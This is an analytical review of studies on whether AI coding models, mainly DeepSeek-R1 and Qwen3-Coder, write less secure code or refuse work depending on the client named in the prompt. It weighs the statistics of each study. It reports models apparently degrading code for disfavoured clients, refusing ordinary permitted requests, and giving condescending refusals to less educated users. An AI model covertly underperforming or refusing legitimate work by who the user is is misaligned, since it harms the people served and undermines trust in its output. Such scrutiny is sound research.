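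The 45% figure also depends on CrowdStrike's wording. In the LessWrong post *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, Kroiz and Singh gave R1 software tasks from an imaginary water-treatment company. They told R1 that the company was based on Falun Gong, promoted its ideology and wanted to take over its Chinese competitors. R1 solved the tasks normally, and began to refuse only when they added that the company was affiliated with a "Falun Gong terrorist group". A Falun Gong practitioner who asks R1 for code therefore runs a real risk of refusal, but nobody can say how large that risk is for requests in general.

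### Flaws in the code

With nothing added to the system prompt, 19% of R1's answers contained vulnerable code, which was good for its time. *CrowdStrike says it found a killswitch in DeepSeek* (Bushell-Embling, 2025) reports rates of 16% for a Western reasoning model with 120 billion weights and 51% for an older kind of Western model with 70 billion.

When the prompt said that the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, R1's rate of insecure code rose from 19% to 27.2%, a relative increase of 43%. Industrial control systems run machinery such as pumps and power stations, so security holes in them can be dangerous.

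This comparison changes both the kind of system and the place. The Washington Post's figures allow a fairer one. For prompts that named no group, they put the flaw rate for industrial control systems at 22.8%, the highest for any type of request.

| Added to the system prompt | Answers with flaws |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 19% |
| Industrial control system | 22.8% |
| Industrial control system, Tibet | 27.2% |
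| Industrial control system, Islamic State | 42.1% |

If all four figures come from the same data, Tibet accounts for only 4.4 of the 8.2 points, and the control system accounts for the rest. They appear to, because 22.8% and 27.2% are exactly 57 and 68 out of 250, which is the number of answers each setting should have.

The largest increase was for the Islamic State, which almost every government treats as an enemy. This fits the explanation that any name with bad associations makes the code worse. However, R1 refused most requests for the Islamic State, and 42.1% of 250 is not a whole number, so CrowdStrike presumably left the refusals out. The tasks R1 did answer may have been easier or harder than usual. The same problem affects any figure for Falun Gong.

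One of the two examples CrowdStrike describes in more detail is the faulty payment script for a Tibetan financial institution. When the prompt named no client, R1 wrote a secure script for the same task. CrowdStrike doesn't say how often it got the same result. With flaw rates of 19% and 27%, it would be easy to find a task where the Tibetan version was worse, and nearly as easy to find one where it was better.

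The other example, the Uyghur web app whose open admin panel exposed its users' data, came from a follow-up test in which CrowdStrike deliberately put many sensitive terms into one long prompt. The prompt asked for a website where local Uyghurs could make contacts, discuss religion and culture, and arrange to meet. For people with relatives in Xinjiang, a leaked membership list could be much worse than an ordinary data breach. CrowdStrike repeated the test several times and found severe flaws every time. In 35% of the versions, R1 stored passwords with weak hashing (the scrambling that protects them if someone steals the database) or none at all.

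When the team asked for a football fan club's website instead, the flaws were much less severe. VentureBeat reported that they "disappeared", but CrowdStrike says that some remained. This comparison is the study's best evidence for a large loss of quality, but it would be more convincing if CrowdStrike had published the number of repeats, the flaw rate for the fan club site and the wording of that request. Some of the difference may come from the task, since a site for religious discussion and private meetings could be harder to build than a fan page.

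### Could the Tibet result be chance?

Suppose that the 19% and the 27.2% each come from 250 independent answers. The standard error of the gap is then

√(0.19 × 0.81 / 250 + 0.272 × 0.728 / 250) ≈ 0.0375, or about 3.8 points.

Dividing the gap by its standard error gives a z-score of about 2.2. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 3% of the time, below the usual 5% threshold. If CrowdStrike had tested only this one setting, it could reasonably call the result significant.

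But it tested 121 settings, and correcting for that many comparisons lowers the significance threshold from 5% to about 0.04%, which requires a z-score of about 3.5. The Tibet result falls well short of that. If R1 had a true flaw rate of 19% in every setting, chance alone would give the worst of the 121 a measured rate of about 25%.

The fairer comparison, between control systems in general and control systems in Tibet, provides even weaker evidence. The 4.4-point gap has a z-score of 1.1, and chance would produce a gap that large about a quarter of the time.

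These calculations also treat the five runs of each task as independent, which they aren't. In the worst case, each setting would have the equivalent of 50 independent results instead of 250, and the z-score for the headline gap would fall from 2.2 to about 1.

Comparing the two clients task by task could recover some of the lost precision. Suppose the average gap across the 50 tasks was 8.2 points. If the gaps had a standard deviation of 20 points, the standard error would be 20/√50, or 2.8 points, and the z-score would be 2.9. If the standard deviation were 40 points, the z-score would be about 1.4. Only CrowdStrike can do this calculation, because it has not published the results for each task.

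CrowdStrike's full data could also support a much stronger conclusion than its headline example does. If the team combined each place or group with all 12 contexts, it had 3,000 answers each for Tibet, for Uyghurs and for prompts with no place or group. The standard error of a gap would then be only about 1 point if the answers are independent, so even a 4-point gap would be hard to attribute to chance. Any correction for multiple comparisons would also have to cover only eight groups. CrowdStrike does say that several additions, including mentions of Falun Gong, Uyghurs and Tibet, made the code significantly less secure, and that claim may well rest on these larger samples. But readers can't check it, because CrowdStrike gives no table of flaw rates and doesn't name its significance test or say whether it corrected for the number of comparisons.

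### The missing comparisons

In *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, a Lawfare newsletter, Uren (2025) suspected CrowdStrike of "cherry-picking particularly egregious results". He pointed out that the company gives a flaw rate for one very specific scenario but none for Taiwan, Hong Kong or Tibet in general, and he assumed those rates were lower. He still thought the underlying worry was justified, because China requires its models to follow official values and there is evidence that DeepSeek's models increasingly do.

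The suspicion seems fair, though it doesn't require assuming bad faith. Anyone who picks a striking example from 121 settings will tend to pick one exaggerated by chance. CrowdStrike's *Benchmaxxing* similarly warns that published AI benchmark results probably come from surprisingly strong runs that are unlikely to be repeated.

More seriously, CrowdStrike does not show whether the triggers also worsened Western models' code. It put the same 30,250 prompts to several other models, but for reasons of space it published little beyond their flaw rates when nothing was added to the prompt. If mentioning Tibet also made an American model's code worse, Chinese political training would be a poor explanation for the gap. The team does report, without giving figures, that a smaller model DeepSeek had trained on R1's answers showed much the same pattern and was often more biased.

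It would also be useful to compare the results with those from prompts containing harmless additions. *Minimal Prompt Perturbations Lead to Code Vulnerabilities* (2026) made small random changes to prompts for several open-weight coding models, including one from DeepSeek, and found that these could lead to security flaws. CrowdStrike's list includes "based in the USA", and prompts with that phrase would be a better baseline than prompts with nothing added.

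The Tom's Hardware article *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests* reports that R1 wrote its most secure code for American clients. This counts against the idea that adding any extra words to a prompt makes the code worse. But ten of the 13 named organisations were American, and four of those were cybersecurity companies. Mentioning a security company in a prompt may lead a model to write more secure code, wherever the company is based.

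### A failed replication

Kroiz and Singh tried four ways of finding the effect:

- They copied CrowdStrike's approach with 20 tasks, five runs of each, two of its best-known triggers and a control. An AI judge scored the code from 1 to 5.
- They replaced the judge's scale with simple yes-or-no questions, such as whether the code was open to SQL injection, an attack that smuggles commands into a database query.
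- They tested whether the triggers made R1 worse at programming in general.
- They used 282 samples from CyberSecEval 4, a set of security tests by Meta and CrowdStrike, and checked the code with software that scans for known kinds of flaw.

They saw no noticeable difference between the triggers and the control in any of these tests. The last test is particularly useful because it doesn't depend on an AI judge.

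However, the first test, with 100 answers for each client, was too small to show much. If the true flaw rates were 19% and 27.2%, a test of that size would find a significant gap only a little more than a quarter of the time. The test with 282 samples would find one about 64% of the time. A tester would need about 410 independent answers per client for an 80% chance of finding the gap, and about 1,500 if the real gap is the 4.4 points that Tibet seems to add.

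Kroiz and Singh's first test also had a baseline flaw rate of 85%, compared with CrowdStrike's 19%, so the two teams can't have measured the same thing. Kroiz and Singh counted any score of 3 or more as vulnerable, while CrowdStrike doesn't say where it drew the line. Kroiz and Singh also acknowledged that they had no security background and might have written poor tasks or instructions for the judge. One commenter read R1's answers and agreed that the code was very insecure, which suggests that the tasks invited mistakes. When 85% of programs are already flawed, a trigger can't raise a yes-or-no count by much, and the count misses any increase in how severe the flaws are.

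The two teams may not have tested the same model either. DeepSeek released an updated R1 in May 2025, and Kroiz and Singh don't say in their post which version they used. Where a model runs can also affect its answers. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) put 100 questions on subjects sensitive in China to R1 and found that its answers differed significantly from those of other models. The copy of R1 on Amazon's cloud service showed no such difference.

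The failed replication is therefore some evidence against a large and general loss of quality, such as a doubling of the flaw rate whenever a prompt mentions Falun Gong, but it can't rule out a rise of a few percentage points. CrowdStrike's larger samples and its Uyghur website make a small rise for some clients plausible, though the published evidence doesn't establish it. Later tests can't show what R1 did because they used other models. For example, *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing's Adversaries* (Luria, 2026) describes a test of Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder.

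### Sabotage or side effect?

In September 2025, CrowdStrike's Adam Meyers and other experts gave the Washington Post three possible explanations for the flaws. The model might be sabotaging code on government orders. Its training data might contain worse code from regions such as Tibet. Or the model might have learned to write flawed code for places it associates with rebellion, without being told to. DeepSeek had not responded to the newspaper's request for comment.

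By November, CrowdStrike considered emergent misalignment more plausible than deliberate sabotage, though it said that it lacked the information to determine the cause.

Some reactions went much further. VentureBeat wrote of DeepSeek, "It built it. It shipped it." Uren reports that Darin LaHood, a Republican congressman who had sponsored a bill to ban DeepSeek from government devices, cited the study as proof that the Communist Party would use "any tool at its disposal" against the United States. Uren thought this was not entirely justified on technical grounds.

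CrowdStrike found no severe flaw in nearly three-quarters of R1's programs for the Tibetan control system, so sabotage looks unlikely. Regional training data isn't a very convincing explanation either. Little public code is labelled as coming from Tibet, and a shortage of good Tibetan code would not explain why the results were worst for the Islamic State.

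## Do later tests find that the named client changes code quality?

Two companies have since tested newer Chinese models with prompts much like CrowdStrike's. Both found that Qwen3-Coder, Alibaba's programming model, wrote less secure code for some American clients. One also found that the model's apps leaked private data more often when the client was a Hong Kong democracy group. The evidence about other Chinese models is weak, and neither company has published flaw rates for Uyghur, Tibetan or Falun Gong clients.

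### Booz Allen's test of five models

The broader of the two studies is *What's in America's Code?* (2026) by Booz Allen, an American consulting firm that works largely for the US government. The firm ran its tests in May and published the results in June. It compared four Chinese models (Qwen3-Coder, MiniMax M2.5, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro) with one American model, Claude Opus 4.6.

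The models worked on eight tasks. Four were to write new programs. Two of these, a PayPal payment script and a web app with an admin panel, closely resemble CrowdStrike's two best-known examples. Three tasks were to add a feature, such as two-factor authentication, to existing code. The last was to find ten security flaws that the testers had planted in a program of about 700 lines.

For each task, the testers changed only who the code was for. The system prompt began with the same sentence as CrowdStrike's and continued with one of 27 endings, which Booz Allen's technical appendix lists. One ending is blank. Ten name American clients, such as a federal agency or a bank, and four name Chinese ones. Seven name groups or causes that Beijing is sensitive about, including a Uyghur human rights group and a financial institution in Tibet. One names the Islamic State, and the last four name harmless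 clients: a football fan club, a personal blog, a photographer and a restaurant.

The headline result compares code written for a US federal agency with code written with no client named. Qwen3-Coder's "vulnerability score" was 130% higher for the agency. The score rose by 20% for MiniMax M2.5 and 5% for DeepSeek V4-Pro, stayed flat for Kimi K2.5, and fell by 18% for Claude.

Booz Allen summarises this as three of four Chinese models writing more vulnerable code for the US government. That count is generous because it includes a rise of only 5%. Claude wrote less vulnerable code for the government, and its change was nearly as large as MiniMax's increase. Changes of that size may be noise, in which case only Qwen3-Coder's result is evidence of a difference. If they are real, the American model also treats clients differently, and federal agencies benefit.

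### How reliable is the 130% figure?

A relative change means little without the starting point. Increases from 0.1 to 0.23 and from 1 to 2.3 are both 130%, but the second matters much more to a client. Booz Allen plots its scores on a scale up to 3.5 without explaining what one unit is. According to the appendix, the testers scored each program using several independent methods, but it doesn't explain how they combined the scores.

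Neither document gives uncertainty ranges. The appendix lists 3,389 runs, but the testers scored only 1,016 of them for vulnerabilities. Across five models and 27 endings, that averages fewer than eight programs for each model and client, spread over several tasks and two languages. The testers repeated some important tests up to 15 times.

An invented example gives a feel for what 15 repeats can detect. Suppose that the score is the number of flaws in a program, and that 15 programs average 1 flaw with no client and 2.3 flaws for the agency. If flaws occur at random, the variance of each count equals its average, so the standard error of the gap is

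√(1/15 + 2.3/15) ≈ 0.47 flaws.

The gap of 1.3 flaws is then 2.8 standard errors, and chance would produce a gap that large less than 1% of the time. A rise of 20% would be only about half a standard error, or about one standard error with 60 programs for each client. So Qwen3-Coder's result could well be real, but those of MiniMax and DeepSeek would be indistinguishable from chance. All of these results are less certain than this suggests, because flaws tend to cluster in the same programs.

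Booz Allen attributes the unscored runs to refusals, but refusals are unlikely to explain all of them. The models would have had to refuse about 70% of all requests, yet the five models refused an average of only 35% of the prompts that the testers designed to provoke refusals. Some of the unscored runs were presumably audits, which produce a list of flaws rather than a new program.

The choice of baseline is also disappointing, because the study included better ones. A federal agency may need more elaborate software than an unnamed client, and more elaborate software has more room for mistakes. Booz Allen did not publish a comparison between the US agency and "a People's Republic of China central government agency", another of the 27 endings, which would largely remove that problem. It also did not publish a comparison with the four harmless clients, which would at least show how much any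 added phrase changes the score.

The study also used longer descriptions, or personas, which differ in much more than nationality. The neutral persona is a senior software engineer with a project to build. The American one works for a defence contractor on classified systems, submits all code to "rigorous security review", must meet named government standards and takes pride in "hardened, production-grade code". A difference in code quality between the two could come from the employer, the secrecy, the security instructions or the length of the prompt. Security instructions should make code safer, so they would probably hide a bias against Americans more often than create the appearance of one. But strict standards could lead a weak model to write complicated code it can't get right.

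Two other personas make a much fairer comparison because they describe engineers at a Chinese and an American telecommunications company in almost the same words, each with its own country's security standards. Booz Allen gives no flaw scores for them. It is also unclear which kind of prompt produced the 130% figure, because the chart's title refers to a "persona" while its example uses the phrase "for a U.S. government agency".

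Kimi's results count against any general claim about Chinese models. Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software* notes that Kimi had the lowest vulnerability score of all five models, below Claude's. Yet Booz Allen writes that Chinese models "produced less secure code in general" and recommends that the US government block them by default, along with other models it considers untrusted.

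The testers gave the models tasks for Uyghur, Tibetan, Falun Gong, Taiwanese and Hong Kong clients, but Booz Allen gives no flaw score for any of them. Those scores would be the study's most relevant data on disfavoured groups. Booz Allen reports only that topics such as Taiwanese independence and the Hong Kong democracy movement led to the strongest refusals or to "noticeably more vulnerable code".

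### The China and Russia versions of a request

A separate part of the study measured refusals. The testers wrote 20 requests for help with US government work, most of them in pairs that differed only in the foreign country involved. In one pair, the first request was for a tool to detect Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state hacking group, and the second was for a tool to detect Cozy Bear, a Russian one. If a model refuses only the Volt Typhoon request, the reason can't be a general reluctance to help American agencies.

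This is a good design, but the results contradict each other. Booz Allen states that every Chinese vendor complied with the Russian version and refused the Chinese version "in all cases", and that the pattern held across "all five vendors", which would include the American one. But Help Net Security lists refusal rates for the China-related requests of 80% for MiniMax, 54% for Qwen3-Coder, 32% for Kimi, 8% for DeepSeek and 2% for Claude. Booz Allen might mean that each model refused each Chinese version at least once in several attempts, but it doesn't say so in the appendix. The appendix also has no refusal rates for the Russian versions, so readers can't calculate the gap the design was meant to measure.

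The list contains 11 requests about China and 9 about Russia. The two without a Russian counterpart are an app for Chinese whistleblowers and a secure messaging app for the Uyghur diaspora. These are also the two requests most directly intended to help people whom the Chinese government disfavours. If a model refused the messaging app, it would be unclear whether it did so because the app is for Uyghurs or because it would refuse to build secure messaging for any exile group.

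The models' written reasoning is more informative about motives, though Booz Allen published only a few examples. When a prompt named a Falun Gong organisation as the client for the web app, DeepSeek V4-Pro reasoned that Falun Gong "is banned in China" and that it was "better to decline". DeepSeek-R1 had reasoned similarly in CrowdStrike's tests, so this pattern persisted, at least in some form, in a much later DeepSeek model. Kimi also cited Chinese law when it refused, even in English.

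In another example, MiniMax was given a task involving missile telemetry (the data a missile sends back in flight). It cited a rule against military assistance, considered refusing, and then wrote code that tried to load six software libraries that don't exist. Booz Allen presents this as a model quietly degrading its work after detecting a forbidden subject. But the errors may also have occurred because the task was unusual and the model's training data included little public code for it. Requesting the same military software for a Chinese client would help distinguish between these explanations.

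Booz Allen is more cautious than some of its readers about whether the flaws are intentional. It writes, "We do not have proof that code flaws are intentionally introduced," and describes the results as "a snapshot in time from a single experiment". It also found no backdoors.

### Hirundo's attacks on running apps

In October 2026 Hirundo, a company that edits open-weight models to remove unwanted behaviour, published Luria's write-up of a narrower study that is much easier to interpret. Hirundo repeatedly asked a 30-billion-weight version of Qwen3-Coder for the same web service, which lets people create an account and save a secret that nobody else should see.

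Hirundo took this task from BaxBench, a public benchmark that tests whether models can write correct and secure backends, the parts of an app that run on a server (Vero, Mündler and colleagues, *BAXBENCH*, 2025). The benchmark starts each app and attacks it with ready-made exploits. Hirundo counted an app as exploitable if at least one attack worked. The attacks run the same way whatever the client's name, whereas an AI judge could react to it.

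Hirundo built 190 apps for each of three named clients: a US defence contractor, a Chinese defence contractor and a Hong Kong democracy group. The neutral comparison had 380 apps, half with no client and half for a local football fan club. Hirundo also ran a smaller test in which every prompt told the model to follow good security practice. It built 70 apps with each of three prompts, one for the US contractor and two neutral.

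The company then repeated all the tests with a copy of the model edited to remove the Chinese Communist Party's positions. The fullest account of the results from outside the company is SecurityLab's *Скрытый коммунизм в строках кода или обычная криворукость?* (2026), a Russian news article whose title means "Hidden communism in lines of code or ordinary clumsiness?"

| Comparison | Original model | Edited model |
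|---|---|---|
| Exploitable apps: US contractor and Chinese contractor | 70% and 59% | 56% and 55% |
| Apps that leak secrets: Hong Kong group and neutral clients | 47% and 37% | 26% and 30% |
| Exploitable apps, with security instruction: US contractor and neutral clients | 74% and 59% | 49% and 48% |

The main flaw was a missing check on who owns a piece of data. Suppose a user's secret is stored as record 41. The faulty app checks that the user is logged in, but if the user requests record 42, it returns someone else's secret. Such a leak could be far worse for a Hong Kong democracy group, whose members may face prosecution, than for a fan club.

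Tools that scan code for suspicious patterns are bad at finding this flaw, because the flaw is a missing line. SecurityLab reports that Hirundo ran a popular scanner, Semgrep, on 1,840 apps with a set of Meta's rules. The scanner flagged two, while the attacks succeeded against 1,144. This weakens the failed attempt to repeat CrowdStrike's result as evidence, because Kroiz and Singh's largest test of DeepSeek-R1 relied on a scanner, which may have missed flaws of this kind for both the sensitive clients and the control.

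### Are Hirundo's gaps larger than chance?

The gap between the American and Chinese contractors is 11 percentage points, or 19% in relative terms. If all 190 apps for each client count, the standard error is

√(0.70 × 0.30 / 190 + 0.59 × 0.41 / 190) ≈ 0.049, or 4.9 points.

The z-score is therefore about 2.2, and chance alone would produce a gap this large between 2% and 3% of the time. The true gap could plausibly be from about 1 to 21 points. If some apps failed to start and Hirundo left them out, the uncertainty is greater. With 150 apps for each client, the z-score would be 2.0, just past the usual threshold.

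The other two gaps have z-scores of about 2.3. Luria describes them as increases of 28% and 27%, which correspond to gaps of 10 and 15 points.

The strength of this evidence depends on when Hirundo chose its comparisons. Each of the three headline results uses a different pair of clients. Four kinds of client and two measures allow 12 comparisons, and the test with the security instruction adds two more. Correcting for all 14 would require a z-score of about 2.9, which none of the three gaps reaches, but that correction is conservative because the comparisons overlap. Together, the three gaps are fairly strong evidence if Hirundo chose these comparisons in advance, since chance would rarely produce three such gaps in the expected direction, but much weaker evidence if it chose them afterwards.

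The choice of task is a bigger limitation. The anoni.net community's *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026) notes that Hirundo tried 11 tasks on a small sample and kept the one with the clearest gap. This is a sensible way to find something to study, and it doesn't make the result for that task wrong, provided the main test used new apps. But that result is weak evidence about Qwen3-Coder's programming in general. If the other ten tasks had no gap, the average gap across all 11 would be 1 point.

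CrowdStrike's test used 50 tasks, so its results apply more broadly to programming, but its flaw rate for any single client is less precise.

Hirundo also tested apps that BaxBench would normally leave out. The benchmark's public ranking scores only apps that pass a full check of their functions, which Luria says would have excluded most of what such a small model writes. Hirundo therefore attacked every app that ran and let users sign up and log in. Some of these apps may have been too broken for a real client to use, and nobody knows whether the gap would be the same among apps that fully worked.

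Even the favoured client got poor code. Uren (2026), in *Chinese AI Can Learn to Love the West*, points out that if more than half the apps fail even in the best case, anyone using the model needs other security checks. Those checks would also catch many of the extra flaws in the disfavoured client's app. But they would protect a defence contractor, which has security staff, better than they would protect a small advocacy group that used an AI model because it couldn't afford a programmer.

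### What the edited model shows

Hirundo's most ambitious claim is that political alignment causes the gaps. The company used what it calls behavioural unlearning, which is further training that makes a model lose a particular behaviour. The share of answers with censorship, propaganda or bias fell from 46.6% to 4% on Hirundo's own set of 500 political questions. The three gaps in the code also shrank, and none was statistically significant afterwards, even though the training reportedly included no programming tasks and none of the clients from the experiment.

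This is the closest anyone has come to testing the spillover explanation, that training meant for political topics also changes a model's code. If removing the political behaviour also removes the gap in code quality, the two are probably connected.

However, a gap can lose its significance without shrinking by more than chance would explain. The right test compares the gap before the edit with the gap after it. For the two contractors, the change is

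(70 − 59) − (56 − 55) = 10 points.

All four percentages are uncertain, so the standard error of this change is about 7 points and the z-score is 1.4. If the edit had no effect, a change that large would still occur about 16% of the time. The result with the security instruction is about equally uncertain. The Hong Kong result is stronger, with the gap going from 10 points against the group to 4 points in its favour, a 14-point change with a z-score of about 2.4. The best evidence that the edit helped is therefore for the client that most resembles a persecuted group.

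The edit also seems to have made the code safer for clients with no political significance. Leaks in the neutral apps fell from 37% to 30%, and with the security instruction the share of exploitable neutral apps fell from 59% to 48%. Removing a bias against particular clients would not by itself make neutral apps safer. The edit may have changed how the model approaches this task in general, which could narrow the gaps for reasons unrelated to politics. Anoni.net reports that on the ten other tasks, the edited model's apps were about as exploitable as the original's.

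anoni.net reports that the edited model still had one significant gap, between the US contractor and the neutral client, a football fan club. Hirundo interprets this as the model now reacting to the type of organisation instead of the country. That is plausible, because the edited model's apps for the two contractors were almost equally exploitable. If so, describing a client as a defence contractor can affect the code for reasons unrelated to Chinese politics, which makes a fan club a poor baseline for a contractor.

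The edited model supports the claim of a political cause but doesn't prove it. A useful next step would be a placebo edit, in which Hirundo uses the same amount of training to make the model unlearn something irrelevant, such as its opinions about food. If the gaps survived that edit and disappeared only after the political one, the case for a political cause would be much stronger.

Luria also writes that the study "proves the vulnerability is in the weights". This is true. Hirundo ran the model itself, with no filter from Alibaba, so the gap had to come from how the weights respond to the prompt. But CrowdStrike had already run DeepSeek-R1 that way, and even if we know a behaviour is in the weights, we can't tell from that whether it came from news articles, political fine-tuning or a deliberate decision.

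### The dispute over the cause

Hirundo's summary overstates its evidence. Luria describes the CrowdStrike and Booz Allen results as "early evidence of backdoors", although Booz Allen had specifically said that it found none. Luria also compares the model to a sleeper agent, which behaves normally until a trigger appears, but Qwen3-Coder wrote exploitable apps for most clients and somewhat more of them for some. According to anoni.net's summary of Hirundo's questions and answers, Hirundo acknowledges that it can't tell whether anyone put the gap there on purpose.

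The security expert Bruce Schneier called the research interesting but wanted more details on how Hirundo had removed the bias (Schneier 2026, *Bias in Qwen3-Coder Model*). One of his readers asked whether the effect was real or random, and noted that an attacker could also claim that a popular model has a communist bias, then offer a "clean" copy with something worse inside. Luria replied that the company had not made the model unlearn any programming tasks and had worked only on its geopolitical bias. That answers part of Schneier's question, but outsiders would need the training examples to confirm it.

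The same reader asked who would tell a model the final client's identity, which is a fair question about all of these tests. Booz Allen argues that companies do configure coding assistants with several sentences about who they are, and a model working inside a project may also see the client's name in its files. But all three companies put the name in the system prompt, where a model is likely to treat it as important. A name in the footer of a web page might have a smaller effect, or none.

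Sources disagree on whether anyone has checked Hirundo's results. On 29 October SecurityLab wrote that an independent check had cast doubt on the original conclusions. anoni.net looked for replications but had found none by 1 November, nor any response from the Qwen team. Both could be right, since the check may have questioned the conclusions without repeating the experiment. A replication should be fairly easy, because the original model, the edited model and the benchmark are public.

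In late November, Hirundo announced patches for 17 more models built on Qwen (Leybovich, 2026, *Perplexity and Cloudflare Decision Models Carry China Bias*). Companies use these models to decide what their AI systems may answer or do. The tests in the announcement measured how readily the models restrict requests about China, so they can't be used to check the coding results.

### Three studies, different clients

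The table below compares the main tests of named clients so far. It uses CrowdStrike's headline comparison, although a fairer baseline gives a much smaller gap.

| | CrowdStrike | Booz Allen | Hirundo (Luria) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3-Coder, the largest effect of five models | Qwen3-Coder, 30 billion weights |
| Group | Tibetan industrial control system | US federal agency | US defence contractor; Hong Kong democracy group |
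| Measure | Flawed programs, according to an AI judge | Vulnerability score from several methods | Apps that real attacks broke into; apps that leaked secrets |
| Baseline | No client: 19% flawed | No client | Chinese contractor: 59% exploitable; neutral clients: 37% leaked |
| Gap | 8.2 points (43%) | 130% | 11 points (19%); 10 points (28%) |
| Seller's interest | Sells security products | Sells AI evaluation and government technology work | Sells edits to models |

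All three companies gain if customers worry about Chinese models. That is a reason to want the data behind their results and to notice which comparisons they chose to publish, but not to dismiss the results. Hirundo's test is the easiest to repeat, and Booz Allen's is the hardest because the company hid many names in its prompts and did not define its score.

Both later studies found that Qwen3-Coder writes worse code for some American clients, which makes it more likely that the effect is real. Their estimates of its size differ, as expected, because one study compares code written for a federal agency with code written for no named client, while the other compares code written for two contractors.

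It is less clear whether the later tests confirm CrowdStrike's result. According to Tom's Hardware, DeepSeek-R1 wrote its most secure code for American clients, while Qwen3-Coder did worse for them. If Chinese political training generally made models write less secure code for Beijing's rivals, R1 should have done worse for Americans too. Part of the difference may come from CrowdStrike's choice of clients, several of which were security companies. But the two models may also have different faults. The code from DeepSeek's newer V4-Pro barely changed when the client was the federal agency.

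Beijing treats both US defence contractors and Tibetan or Uyghur associations as threats, but the contractors are well-protected suppliers of a rival state, while the associations represent people whom the Chinese government can detain or whose relatives it can punish. The political risks listed in China's technical standard include separatism and harm to the national image, so political training probably covers the associations much more directly than the contractors. A gap in code quality for American agencies therefore doesn't establish a gap for persecuted minorities, which could be larger, smaller or absent.

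The later tests provide one measured result for those minorities. On one task with one small model, leaks rose 10 points when the client was a Hong Kong democracy group. Booz Allen could add to this without running new tests by reporting the scores for two of its 27 endings, "a Uyghur human rights group" and "a US human-rights advocacy organization". Comparing them would show how much the word "Uyghur" matters when the type of organisation stays the same.

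## Do models without such direction also treat users unequally?

American models may also treat clients differently. In Booz Allen's test, Claude scored better on security when the client was a US federal agency. No content law like China's applies to Claude, so a similar gap in a Chinese model isn't by itself evidence of the Chinese government's influence.

Government direction becomes a better explanation for unequal help if the gap is larger than other models show for the same group, or if it follows that government's own list of opponents. For example, a model might help Falun Gong or exiled Uyghurs less well than equally obscure groups that Beijing ignores. American models are the usual comparison, but they are less directed rather than free of direction, because their developers face government purchasing terms and informal pressure.

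### Code for developers of different backgrounds

Gupta and colleagues looked for unequal treatment in tasks unrelated to politics. They gave 1,055 competition-style programming puzzles to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and to GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. Each model attempted every puzzle once with no description of the user and once for each of 18 imaginary developers. The developers varied in nationality (Brazilian, Indian or Spanish), gender (man, woman or non-binary) and experience (one or seven years).

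These details often appeared in the models' output. About 65% of Gemini's answers contained a greeting such as "Olá" or "Namaste". GPT-OSS mentioned nationality in 70% of its written reasoning but in only 17% of its answers, so a tester who read only the answers would underestimate how often the model mentioned it. The team tried five ways of describing the user and kept the one that produced the most such references, so ordinary use may produce fewer.

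Gemini solved 67.6% of the puzzles when the prompt didn't describe the developer. Each of the 18 descriptions lowered that figure, by between 0.2 and 3.6 percentage points, and the average fall was about twice as large for junior developers as for senior ones. After correction for 18 comparisons, only the largest fall was statistically significant, for a non-binary junior developer from India. With that description, Gemini failed 78 puzzles it had solved without one and solved 40 it had failed, a net loss of 38 puzzles, or 3.6% of the total.

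Gemini's performance fell in all 18 comparisons, but this is weaker evidence than it may seem because they all use the same neutral run. If Gemini happened to do slightly better than usual on that run, every description would seem to make it worse.

GPT-OSS showed the opposite pattern. It solved 36.7% of the puzzles with no description and between 3.4 and 5.7 points more with each of the 18 descriptions. Unfinished answers may explain much of this. The model often ran out of space while reasoning, which left 275 puzzles without a usable answer when there was no description and an average of about 203 when there was one. The published accuracies appear to be shares of all 1,055 puzzles, so an unfinished answer counted as a failure. The 72 extra unfinished answers could account for all of the average gain of about 48 puzzles, although most were on hard puzzles that the model might have failed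 anyway.

The clearest effect was on maintainability, a score for how easy code is to understand and change. Gemini's code averaged 75.6 with no description of the developer. The score dropped by about 2 to 4 points for senior developers and 5 to 10 points for junior ones, with the largest drop for a junior woman from Spain. All 18 drops were significant. The paper's abstract describes these effects as negligible, but its results table labels only two of them negligible. GPT-OSS showed no significant change.

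A lower score doesn't always mean worse help. Gemini may have written longer, more explanatory code for beginners, which some of them would welcome. It also sometimes added text in the developer's own language, which Gupta and colleagues warn could distort the score.

They found no systematic pattern in security flaws. A scanner produced 40 warnings, all minor, about Gemini's roughly 20,000 programs, and 916 about GPT-OSS's 16,117. These results offer limited reassurance because competition puzzles rarely involve passwords, databases or other people's private records, so a model has few chances to make the mistakes that CrowdStrike and Hirundo found. Scanners also tend to miss flaws like the main one in Hirundo's test.

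None of the 18 descriptions mentioned politics or a persecuted group. The study is good evidence that irrelevant personal details can change the code an American model writes, but it doesn't show how the same models would treat a Uyghur association or an opposition party.

### Less educated and foreign users

Some older American models gave less accurate answers to users who seemed less educated. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara put a short biography of the user before multiple-choice questions, some on school science and some on common misconceptions. They revised the paper in November 2025, and a major AI conference published it in March 2026, but it tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3-8B, which date from 2023 and 2024, so its results describe past models.

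On the questions about misconceptions, all three models were significantly less accurate for less educated users and for non-native English speakers than when given no biography. Accuracy fell most for users who were both. On the science questions, the gaps were smaller, and GPT-4's were not significant.

Claude also refused almost 11% of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6% of questions asked without a biography. GPT-4 and Llama refused these users less than 2% of the time. When Poole-Dayan and colleagues read the refusals, they judged about 44% of Claude's replies to less educated users to be condescending, patronising or mocking. In one, Claude wrote that the terminology seemed outside "the scope of your life experiences in your small village". In many cases, Claude had answered the same question correctly for someone else.

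The results by country don't closely match the American government's list of rivals. Among highly educated users, Claude was less accurate for Iranians, but it was more accurate for Chinese users than with no biography. The other two models showed almost no difference between countries. Claude refused some questions from less educated users from Iran or Russia about nuclear power and weapons, but also about anatomy and Judaism, so security concerns may not explain all the refusals.

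Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that the cause may lie partly in the training text and partly in the human ratings used in fine-tuning. Raters who know little about a subject may prefer answers that confirm what they already believe, and a model could learn from their ratings to give less accurate answers to users who seem to know little. The effect may be smaller in real use, because AI models wrote many of the biographies and tend to exaggerate stereotypes.

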